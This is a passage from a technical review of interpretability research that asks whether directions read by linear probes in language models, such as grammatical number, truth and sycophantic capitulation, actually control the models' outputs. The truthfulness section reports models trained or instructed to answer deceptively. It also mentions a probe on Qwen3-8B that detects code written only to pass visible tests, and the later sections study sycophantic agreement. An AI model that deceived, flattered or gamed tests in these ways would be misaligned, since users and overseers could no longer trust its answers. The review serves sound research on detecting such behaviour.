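Ravfogel and colleagues also measured subject–verb agreement, but they edited a property that affects the verb less directly. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT represented the hidden verb as inside the clause, it should be more likely to predict a verb that agrees with "officers". Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to make the vector at the hidden verb encode "inside the clause" or "outside the clause", without editing number. To keep number out of the probes' directions, they trained the probes only on past-tense sentences, in which most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural.

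Linear probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with more than 90% accuracy at every layer of BERT-base after the input embeddings, but the edits had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8. Edits that encoded "inside the clause" raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 points, from about 8%. Edits that encoded "outside the clause" lowered it by at most 2 points, though there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside the clause" edits lowered the probability of an error by up to 16 points.

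The control sentences make general damage unlikely. When both nouns had the same number, or when there was no relative clause, the edits made no significant difference. Edits along ten sets of random directions produced small changes that didn't match the predictions. Errors in sentences that the edit should not affect rose somewhat only at strengths well above the one Ravfogel and colleagues used, especially α = 8. They suggest that such strong edits may take the vectors too far from natural ones.

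The layers where the edit has the expected effect are consistent with Lasri and colleagues' results. Information about whether the verb is inside the clause helps BERT select the noun whose number the verb should match, and BERT has to use it while number information is still moving to the verb. By layer 9, most of the number information has reached the verb. A probe can still read the clause boundary just as easily, but changing it no longer has the expected effect on the verb.

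AlterRep makes INLP's probes read the intended value for both number and the clause boundary. Editing number in BERT's last layer changed nearly every answer, while the largest average shift from editing the clause boundary was 14 points. Effect sizes can therefore be used to compare the quality of edits only if the edits target the same property and layer.

Hao and Linzen take small effects like these as a sign that linear directions make up only a small part of how the model represents the feature. That is possible, but the clause boundary affects the verb only by determining which noun it agrees with, and BERT may have other clues about which noun that is. Ravfogel and colleagues also edited only the hidden verb's vector, so the vectors of all the other words still encoded the original sentence structure.

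## Truthfulness: features the probe reads and features the model acts on

The form of a sentence usually shows whether its subject is singular, but not whether the sentence is true, so a model needs facts it learned in training to judge "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". A truth probe predicts from the model's vectors whether a statement is true. These probes are often accurate, but edits based on them have changed many of a model's answers in some experiments and almost none in others.

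### Truth or the expected answer?

In many datasets the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) separated the two with a game. The prompt gave the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model had to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it deceived the rival in every test, and then trained a truth probe only on conversations with the ally.

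On conversations with the rival, this probe scored 0.006 at the last layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranked the true numbers almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors, though it had about twice as many training examples. The vectors therefore still contained the true number, but the prompt stated that number, so the probe may have read only a copy of it. Jayabahu makes no claim about whether the model uses what either probe reads.

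### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents a model's vector as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation f, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a particular vector. An SAE has thousands of features, but most are inactive (f = 0) in any one vector. The sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … closely approximates the original vector. To remove a feature, researchers subtract its fd from the original vector.

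In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features to compare what a truth probe reads with what the model acts on. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively to statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, and to negated versions of those statements. The probe read the layer 20 vector at the last token of the prompt and separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98 on the same scale. Under a deceptive instruction the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so Jayabahu's ambiguity applies here too, with the sign reversed.

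Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

- Alignment with the probe is the size of w·d, where w is the probe's direction. It measures how much the probe's reading would change if the feature's activation rose by one unit.
- Sensitivity is how much the margin between "True" and "False" responds to a tiny change in the feature's activation, averaged over many statements.

Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the margin was most sensitive. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for the top 16, 50, 100 and 200 features. Chance alone would produce less than one match in the top 100, so the two rankings are related, but only weakly.

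### Removing the features from Gemma

Next, they removed three groups of equal size: features near the top of both rankings (shared), features near the top of only the probe's ranking (probe-only), and random features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid answer, "True" or "False", every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing either of the other groups did, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

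The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The flip rate rose to 31% when they removed 96 shared features but fell to 10% when they removed all 126, because removing the lowest-ranked ones moved the margin in the opposite direction.

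It may seem unsurprising that the shared features had the larger effect, since the researchers had picked them partly for their influence on the margin. But influence alone was a poor guide. A further comparison, averaged over five runs with 16 features in each group, gave these results:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
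| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Tiwari and colleagues found the features in the top row by training a set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, which takes into account how active each feature is. These features moved the probe's reading most and also flipped the most answers, so some features that the probe reads do affect the model's answers. The features with little effect were those that point in the probe's direction, whether or not they are active.

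For example, suppose a probe reads the first entry of a vector and the output margin equals the second. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and activation 0.1, and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2, so the vector is (1.3, 1.6). Feature 1 is better aligned with the probe, but it contributes only 0.1 of the probe's reading of 1.3, and feature 2 contributes the other 1.2. Removing feature 1 leaves the margin at 1.6, while removing feature 2 reduces it to 0.

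The example also shows a limit of this kind of test. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (0, 1.6) and leaves the margin unchanged, so removing feature 2 changed the output through the part of the feature that the probe doesn't read. To test the probe's direction itself, researchers have to remove that direction. Tiwari and colleagues did this and flipped 18.1% of the answers, which is good evidence that Gemma's answers depend to some extent on that direction.

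### Flips towards "False"

The flips did not make the model more truthful. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Part of this imbalance arises because Gemma had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the edit, so far more answers could change from "True" to "False". But the edit also flipped a larger share of the "True" answers (12.1%) than of the "False" ones (4.4%). Tiwari and colleagues say this is because the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False". An SAE's activations are never negative, so subtracting a feature that supports "True" can only reduce that support, whatever the statement. Removing grammatical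 number along a probe's direction, by contrast, moves singular and plural vectors towards each other.

The effect also varied by topic and wording. In a sample with equal numbers of each kind of statement, removing the shared features flipped 24% of the answers for affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary and 13% for negated ones. For statements about animal classes, it flipped none of the answers when the statements were affirmative and 14% when they were negated.

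### What the autoencoder leaves out

The SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with Gemma's original vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted features from the original vectors, so anything the SAE had missed remained, and the model could still use it.

The method was also applied to a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing 50 of the features that contributed most flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed vectors, but only 2.1% on the original ones. A researcher who worked only with reconstructions would have thought the probe relied on those features.

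The truth probe probably doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Removing sixteen features flipped 17.6% of Gemma's answers, and removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, though the flipped answers may not have been the same. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the top 30 features under the weakest and strongest penalties had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 means identical lists. Probes that classify about equally well can therefore rely on almost entirely different features, so it makes little sense to ask which features a truth probe uses without specifying the probe.

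### Features for the probe and features for the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a sharper separation between the features a probe reads and those the model acts on in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate the output of a feed-forward step. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's top prediction for the next token. They then removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score.

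They did this for four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness, and reasoning (whether answering a question takes several steps or a single fact). The probes' training and test data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Concept | Probe accuracy | Probe score before removal | Probe score after removal | Top predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity | 90.0% | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
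| | Sentiment | 80.1% | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% |
| | Reasoning | 87.6% | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% |
| | Truthfulness | 88.2% | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% |
| | Sentiment | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 | 0% |
| | Reasoning | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0% |
| | Truthfulness | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |

By contrast, removing the features that appeared only in the trace for the next token changed between 92% and 100% of the top predictions but barely affected the probes' scores. Palit and colleagues conclude that the models represent a concept and produce an output through separate mechanisms.

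The way the features were selected explains much of this result. The tracing method keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the next token's score, and the removed features were all outside that set. If the tracing works, removing them should have little effect on the next token. The result is therefore good evidence for the tracing method, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. Many features contributed to both the probe's score and the next token, and removing those changed 17% to 78% of the top predictions, depending on the model and concept.

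The effect of removing a feature also depends on which output is measured. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, and say the model may predict the harmless word "removed" after it. Predicting the next word often doesn't require judging whether the text is toxic or true. The toxicity might not affect this prediction but still affect the model's answer when someone asks whether the message is offensive.

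Truthfulness is the weakest case in both models. In Llama, the probe was barely better than guessing, the tracing found only about 11 features specific to it, and removing them left its score unchanged, so the 0% in that row isn't evidence that the model ignores a decodable property. In Gemma, the probe worked well, and what it read was partly linked to what the model predicted. Removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the predictions. Removing the features it shared with the next token cut the probe's score by 93% and changed 67% of the predictions.

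Palit and colleagues also used only 50 prompts per concept, so a true rate of up to about 6% could easily have produced no changes. Probe-only features flipped the larger Gemma's answers at about that rate. Some of the figures seem to come from even fewer prompts, since 25% of 50 is not a whole number.

### Minerva and the false premises

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on Italian and English text, with questions that contained a falsehood. They introduced a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. Minerva usually corrected a falsehood that the prompt stated openly, but often accepted one that the question presupposed, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It got 18 of 25 such questions wrong, and 29 of the 125 overall.

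For 25 of the 29 errors, Davide and Collovà found signs that the correct name was present inside the model. A Jacobian lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into scores for words, ranked the correct name among the top ten words in at least one of layers 19 to 29. They then tried to correct the answers to these 25 prompts by projecting one direction out of every position in those layers. Two people judged the answers in the false-name and random conditions without knowing which edit had produced them. An automatic check covered the correct-name and unrelated-word conditions.

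| Direction removed | Outputs changed, out of 25 | Answers corrected, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth probe's direction | 3 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| The correct name | 12 | 0 |
| The false name | 22 | 11 |

The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Each prompt with a false premise was paired with one that had a true premise, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The probe reached 0.77 at layer 10. Davide and Collovà take the probe's lack of effect as proof that a decodable property need not control the model's output.

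This conclusion is weaker because the removal took place in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate. By then Minerva may already have used the information from layer 10, or moved it to other directions.

Removing the probe's direction also changed fewer outputs than removing a random one, which suggests that the vectors had very small components along it. Jiang explains that this can happen when researchers rescale every entry of the vectors to the same spread before training a probe, because the resulting direction can give large weights to entries that barely vary in the model itself. In one pretrained model, Jiang found a probe direction that accounted for no more of the vectors' variation than a random direction. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but more thorough removal with INLP showed that the model needed the property. Jiang therefore disregards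 the result of removing a single direction unless that direction accounts for at least three times as much variation as a random one.

The most serious problem is that even a perfect removal might not have corrected any answers. The probe distinguishes false premises from true ones. If Minerva uses this distinction, it presumably does so to correct false premises. Erasing the distinction should then make the model worse at correcting them, but it had already failed to do so on all 25 prompts. The 96 prompts that Minerva answered correctly would have been a better test, as would a counterfactual edit that makes a false premise look more clearly false.

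A simpler explanation for the intervention that worked is that Davide and Collovà derived the false name's direction from the model's own output weights for that name. By the margin rule, the output is then almost certain to respond to that direction. Removing it makes the false name less likely, and in 11 cases the correct name replaced it. Five more answers were partly corrected and three got worse. On 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, removing the correct name's direction eliminated the name from 99 answers. One of those answers attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". These edits control which name the model writes, and a model can write the correct name without using any general representation of truth.

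### Truth directions that do change answers

Earlier work had found truth directions with large effects. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models prompts with two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third statement to label.

To find which vectors influenced the model's prediction, they took a prompt with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its vectors one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. One group of influential vectors was at the end of the statement and its full stop, so they edited those. They added a truth direction to the vectors of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The shift was just large enough for the probe to read the average false statement as an average true one.

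The edits were tested on translations of Spanish words, while the probes were trained on statements about other topics, such as cities. An effect of 0 in the table means the edit didn't change the model's answers. An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
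|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

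The difference in means is the average vector of true statements minus the average vector of false ones, the same direction that mean projection removes. Probes based on it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as logistic regression did. But in the 13B model, with both directions learned from cities, shifts along the difference in means had about five times as much effect as shifts along the logistic regression direction. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression was sometimes slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

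Marks and Tegmark explain why two good probes can point in different directions. Suppose true statements have the vectors (1 + t, t) and false ones (−1 + t, t), where t is an unrelated feature that varies from one statement to the next and averages 0. The difference in means is (2, 0). Adding it to a false statement's vector gives the vector of a true statement with the same t. Logistic regression finds a better classifier, the first entry minus the second, which is always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Moving a false statement's vector along this probe's direction until the reading is 1 means adding (1, −1), which gives the vector of a true statement whose t is lower by 1.

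The effect on the model depends on how the output uses t. If the margin equals the first entry, the difference in means raises it by 2, while the logistic-regression shift raises it by 1. If the margin is the sum of both entries, the logistic-regression shift has no effect, because the change in t cancels the change in truth. The logistic-regression shift is also shorter, at 1.41 units compared with 2. With Marks and Tegmark's scaling, it can never be longer than the difference in means, so the size of the edits may explain part of the gap in their results.

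A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, though. The difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, whether or not it relates to truth. The last two rows of the table come from text with no factual content, which differed only in whether the final word was likely or unlikely. Probes trained on this text were worse than chance at identifying truth in some datasets, yet its difference in means still moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. In the Spanish statements, truth correlates very strongly with how probable the text is, so a direction for probability could be mistaken for a truth direction.

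More accurate probes did not always give more effective edits, either. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements in the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the difference in means' effect on turning false into true from 0.71 to 0.26.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, has some directions that separate true from false in only one domain, such as logic or fiction, and others that do so in every domain. Shifts along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Shifts along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence, even though a probe could read truth from that direction in all the domains. The researchers suggest that the general direction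 may play no part in making the model's answers truthful.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

The margin rule is the most direct explanation, because a probe's weights alone don't show how far a vector extends along a direction or how strongly the output responds to it. The features most aligned with Tiwari and colleagues' probe were often barely active, and Minerva's vectors probably extended little along the probe's direction. Palit and colleagues selected features that were unlikely to affect the output. The difference in means does better because its length reflects how far apart true and false statements are, and the most effective group of features in Gemma was also chosen partly for how active its features were.

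The studies also used different tasks. Marks and Tegmark, like Tiwari and colleagues, had their models label statements as true or false, and doing this well required using something that tracks truth. Minerva had to answer questions about populations and painters, and the models in the circuit-tracing study only had to continue a text. A truth direction could matter a great deal for labelling statements but very little for those other outputs.

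The experiments also differ in where the researchers made the edit. Marks and Tegmark looked for influential vectors before training any probes, and Tiwari and colleagues edited a layer next to the one where earlier work had found truth easiest to read. Davide and Collovà chose their layers because names were readable there.

There is direct evidence that the choice of direction or feature matters. Marks and Tegmark compared directions in the same model, on the same task and at the same positions, and Tiwari and colleagues did the same with groups of features. The evidence that task and layer matter is less direct, because it comes from comparing studies that also used different models and different kinds of edit. Researchers could test the effect of task by making the same edit to one truth direction in one model, both when the model labels a statement and when it answers a question that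 takes the statement for granted.

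## Sycophancy and sentiment: whether better probes find more effective directions

Removing a probe's direction may have no effect because the probe is poor and has found the wrong direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) presents evidence for this from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The paper studies capitulation, a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects. Removing the direction with the best probe score made one model capitulate less often, while removing lower-scoring directions from two other models had no clear effect.

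### Removing a capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a pool of 568 trivia questions. After the model's first answer, the user objected, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In other objections, the user cited an expert, expressed distress or appealed to what other people think. When the first answer was right, the model's response to the objection counted as a flip if it committed to a wrong answer and as a hold if it stayed right.

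They looked for a direction in the vector at the last token before the second response. They used only questions on which a model had flipped after some objections and held after others. For each question, they subtracted the average hold vector from the average flip vector, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing responses to the same question keeps the question's topic and difficulty from affecting the direction.

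The probe score is the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen hold. Each question's responses were scored using a direction fitted to the other questions. To pass, a direction had to score at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the mean score from 20 runs with shuffled flip and hold labels. Both conditions were set before data collection.

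As a positive control, the same procedure found a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. That direction scored 1.000 in all eight models. The capitulation direction passed only in the three largest, with scores of 0.778 in Qwen 7B, 0.720 in Qwen 14B and 0.710 in Llama 8B.

They then projected the direction out at every layer and counted flips on new questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without the edit:

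| Model | Probe score | Questions | Flip rate before removal | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 (passed) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B, the removal eliminated about 27% of the flips. The share of responses that gave no clear answer barely changed, so the model was keeping its correct answers rather than avoiding the question. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it has an effect. They didn't run the removal on Qwen 14B because of its cost, but they expect it to have no effect there.

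### How far three removals can support a trend

The estimated effects don't rise steadily with the score, since the direction that scored 0.632 reduced flips more than the one that scored 0.710. Even if the score were unrelated to the effect, the best-scoring of three directions would have the largest effect one time in three.

The result for Qwen 1.5B is also too uncertain to count as a clear null. Its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, the drop estimated for Qwen 7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a rough 95% interval of −3 to +8 for the difference. Only the Llama result rules out an effect as large as Qwen 7B's, but Llama differs from Qwen 7B in model family as well as in score. The scores are uncertain too, because they come from 61 to 84 questions per model, at whichever layer scored best.

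Aamir and Bin Adil treat the removal from Qwen 1.5B as a negative control because it shows that the edit doesn't always reduce flips. But it can't show how general damage would affect Qwen 7B. That would require removing random directions from Qwen 7B itself, which they don't report doing.

The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each model saw each question once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. To check for this, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each type. In Qwen 7B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They would have expected values near zero if the original direction had mainly reflected the type of objection.

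None of the three removals shows whether a model needs the information. Jiang trained new probes after removing a single direction from small models, and in 58 of 60 cases their accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On a bracket-counting task, one model lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, even though a new probe could still read the count perfectly. Aamir and Bin Adil removed their direction at every layer, but they don't report training a new probe, so Llama 8B could still have used information about capitulation along other directions.

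### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil list five choices that can change the results of such a study:

- Numerical precision changed about one label in ten. When they ran a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, only 88% to 90% of the labels stayed the same, so they used 32-bit numbers throughout.
- Counting withdrawn answers as capitulation can reverse a comparison. In Qwen 1.5B, simple doubt caused more flips than emotional objections, but emotional objections appeared more harmful once withdrawals counted too.
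- Some objections didn't ask the model to reconsider, and models then often responded to the objection itself. Told that their friends disagreed, some replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.
- The software for editing vectors made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the standard software. This happened equally often with and without the removal, so it shouldn't bias the comparison, but the model wasn't behaving normally.
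- A threshold of two standard deviations above the mean worked poorly for individual attention heads, whose scores on shuffled labels included many extreme values. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840, but its threshold was 0.924.

Grading is another source of error. An AI model graded all the responses, and it agreed with one author on 81% of a sample of 200. Those responses came only from two small models, so the grader's accuracy on Qwen 7B is unknown.

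### Steering compared with removal

Steering means adding a direction to a model's vectors to push its output towards some property, such as positive sentiment. Steering along a direction w of length 1 turns a vector h into h + aw, where the researcher chooses the strength a.

In a linear prediction head, steering changes the margin by a(d·w), whatever h is. By the margin rule, removal lowers the margin by (d·w)(w·h), which also depends on h. If d·w = 2 and w·h = 0.1, removal lowers the margin by 0.2, but steering with a = 3 raises it by 6. So steering can work along a direction that the model hardly uses. A steering effect shows that the output can respond to the direction, but not that it depended on the vector's original position along it, as a removal effect would.

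### Between the best probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions for the same property, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean vectors for texts with and without the property. Σ describes how much the vectors vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When the number λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which vectors from the same group vary a lot, because that variation makes the groups overlap. When λ is very large, the result is the mean difference.

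For example, suppose the mean difference is (3, 1), and within each group the two entries vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. With λ = 0, the direction is (3/9, 1/1), which is parallel to (1, 3). If the variation is normally distributed, this direction has a probe score of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the mean difference. But a push along (1, 3) moves the vector only 60% as far in the direction of the mean difference as an equally long push along (3, 1). If the output responds only to movement in that direction, the direction with the higher probe score is less effective for steering.

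A direction could also look effective just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's predictions after 200 neutral sentences, using the average KL divergence. They compared directions at strengths that produced the same small divergence.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured how the odds of positive and negative words changed after the start of a review. In the table, λ is in multiples of τ, the average variance per entry within a group. The last two columns give the effect of steering at λ = τ, close to the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect:

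| Property | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Relative effect, main test | Relative effect, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. A coarser comparison across ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

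In the main test of sentiment, directions between the best probe and the mean difference steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the texts were matched, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.30 for truthfulness in Gemma is mostly due to a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without an instruction in the prompt.

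A larger margin doesn't always change the answer, but Sadeghi and Becker also counted answers in an experiment that steered the models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction by 7, 9 and 1. The probe's direction was about as effective as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but less effective in Llama.

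### Directions that later layers respond to

Shafran and Geva (*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, 2026) attribute the gap to how strongly the rest of the model responds to a direction. They calculate how much a small step along the direction would change each word's output score, taking all the later layers into account. The direction's capacity is the standard deviation of these changes, weighted by each word's current probability.

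Suppose "opens" and "open" each have a probability of 0.5. If a push raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the capacity is 1. If it raises both by 1, the capacity is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. For small pushes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the capacity times the square of the push's strength. Shafran and Geva found that this formula closely predicted the effects of pushes in random directions.

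In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the vector's dimensions. These directions varied with the text. On average, mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than trained probes, and trained probes had 38% more than random directions.

They then trained probes for 50 concepts using only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. Median accuracy at detecting a concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. To measure steering, they had an AI model rate how clearly the generated text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The restricted probes improved the median combined score by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, mostly because the text expressed the concept more clearly. The ordinary probes had apparently put much of their weight on directions that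 added little accuracy and had little effect on the output. However, the restricted probes often did only about as well as the mean difference, which is much simpler to calculate.

Even when capacity is high, steering works only if the concept's words already have some probability and the push favours those words over others. In Shafran and Geva's test on 16,000 texts, steering was 84% less effective when capacity was low and 95% less effective when the concept's words were hard to promote. When the push favoured the wrong words, it could suppress the concept. Shafran and Geva did not test removal.

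A simpler test applies the model's output step directly to a vector from a middle layer and checks whether the result is already the right next word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used this test on 24 properties, each with two possible answers. The test's accuracy at its best layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. For sequences such as days of the week, a nonlinear probe on Gemma-2-2B identified the next item over 90% of the time at layer 5, but the output step could not identify it at all before layer 18. Steering at layer 13 had no effect.

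Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at one layer changed the vectors there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When the researchers steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted until the output.

### Separating compliance from factual agreement

An edit that makes a model less sycophantic may also make it reject true claims. Qwen 7B corrected 19.4% of its initially wrong answers after an objection, and Aamir and Bin Adil don't report whether their edit also reduced these corrections.

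*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) looked for this kind of side effect when steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 25 topics, a user stated a view in one conversation and the opposite view in another, and asked each time whether the model agreed. The model usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which suggests compliance. It rarely accepted the false view on clear factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth.

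Buchan averaged the vectors that preceded disagreement, subtracted the average of those that preceded agreement, and added the result at layer 8. On the topics where the model had been compliant, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements also fell, by 14% from a start of 96%. The gap between the two effects was 75 points, compared with about 7 for a random direction.

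The vectors for the two kinds of agreement varied along mostly different directions. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same vectors at random. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from a model's vectors without being "writable" through them.

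The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because Buchan calculated the direction from agreement and disagreement in general, so there was no particular reason to expect it to target compliance. A more direct test would steer along the difference between compliant and factual agreement. The compliant topics were also mostly matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, so the vectors may have differed by subject matter rather than by the reason for agreeing.

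*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a definition that could avoid this problem. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model accepts a false claim after correctly answering a neutral version of the question. Researchers can then compare sycophantic agreement to the model's agreement with true claims about the same subjects.

### Does an effective direction need a good probe score?

A high probe score does not guarantee an effective direction. Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probes for Llama and Qwen scored 0.96, but in the main test, steering with them at λ = τ had only about a quarter of the effect of steering with the mean difference. Llama 8B's capitulation direction also met the score threshold, but removing it had no detectable effect.

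A direction doesn't need a good probe score to steer a model either. All six of Sadeghi and Becker's mean differences moved the output the intended way, though their probe scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. But in each case, another direction scored at least 0.96 as a probe for the same property. Steering may therefore require the model to represent the property clearly, even if the steering direction is a mediocre probe.

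This may also explain why the capitulation study seems to point the other way. Aamir and Bin Adil used a mean difference in every model, so their score depended on how clearly each model separated flips from holds. Sadeghi and Becker changed only the direction, keeping the model and property the same. A mean difference could be more effective in models that separate the two groups more clearly, even though adjusting the direction to improve its probe score makes it less effective. For removal, the only evidence that clearer separation makes a mean difference more effective is one positive result, in Qwen 7B.

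## How to read a change in task accuracy next to probe scores

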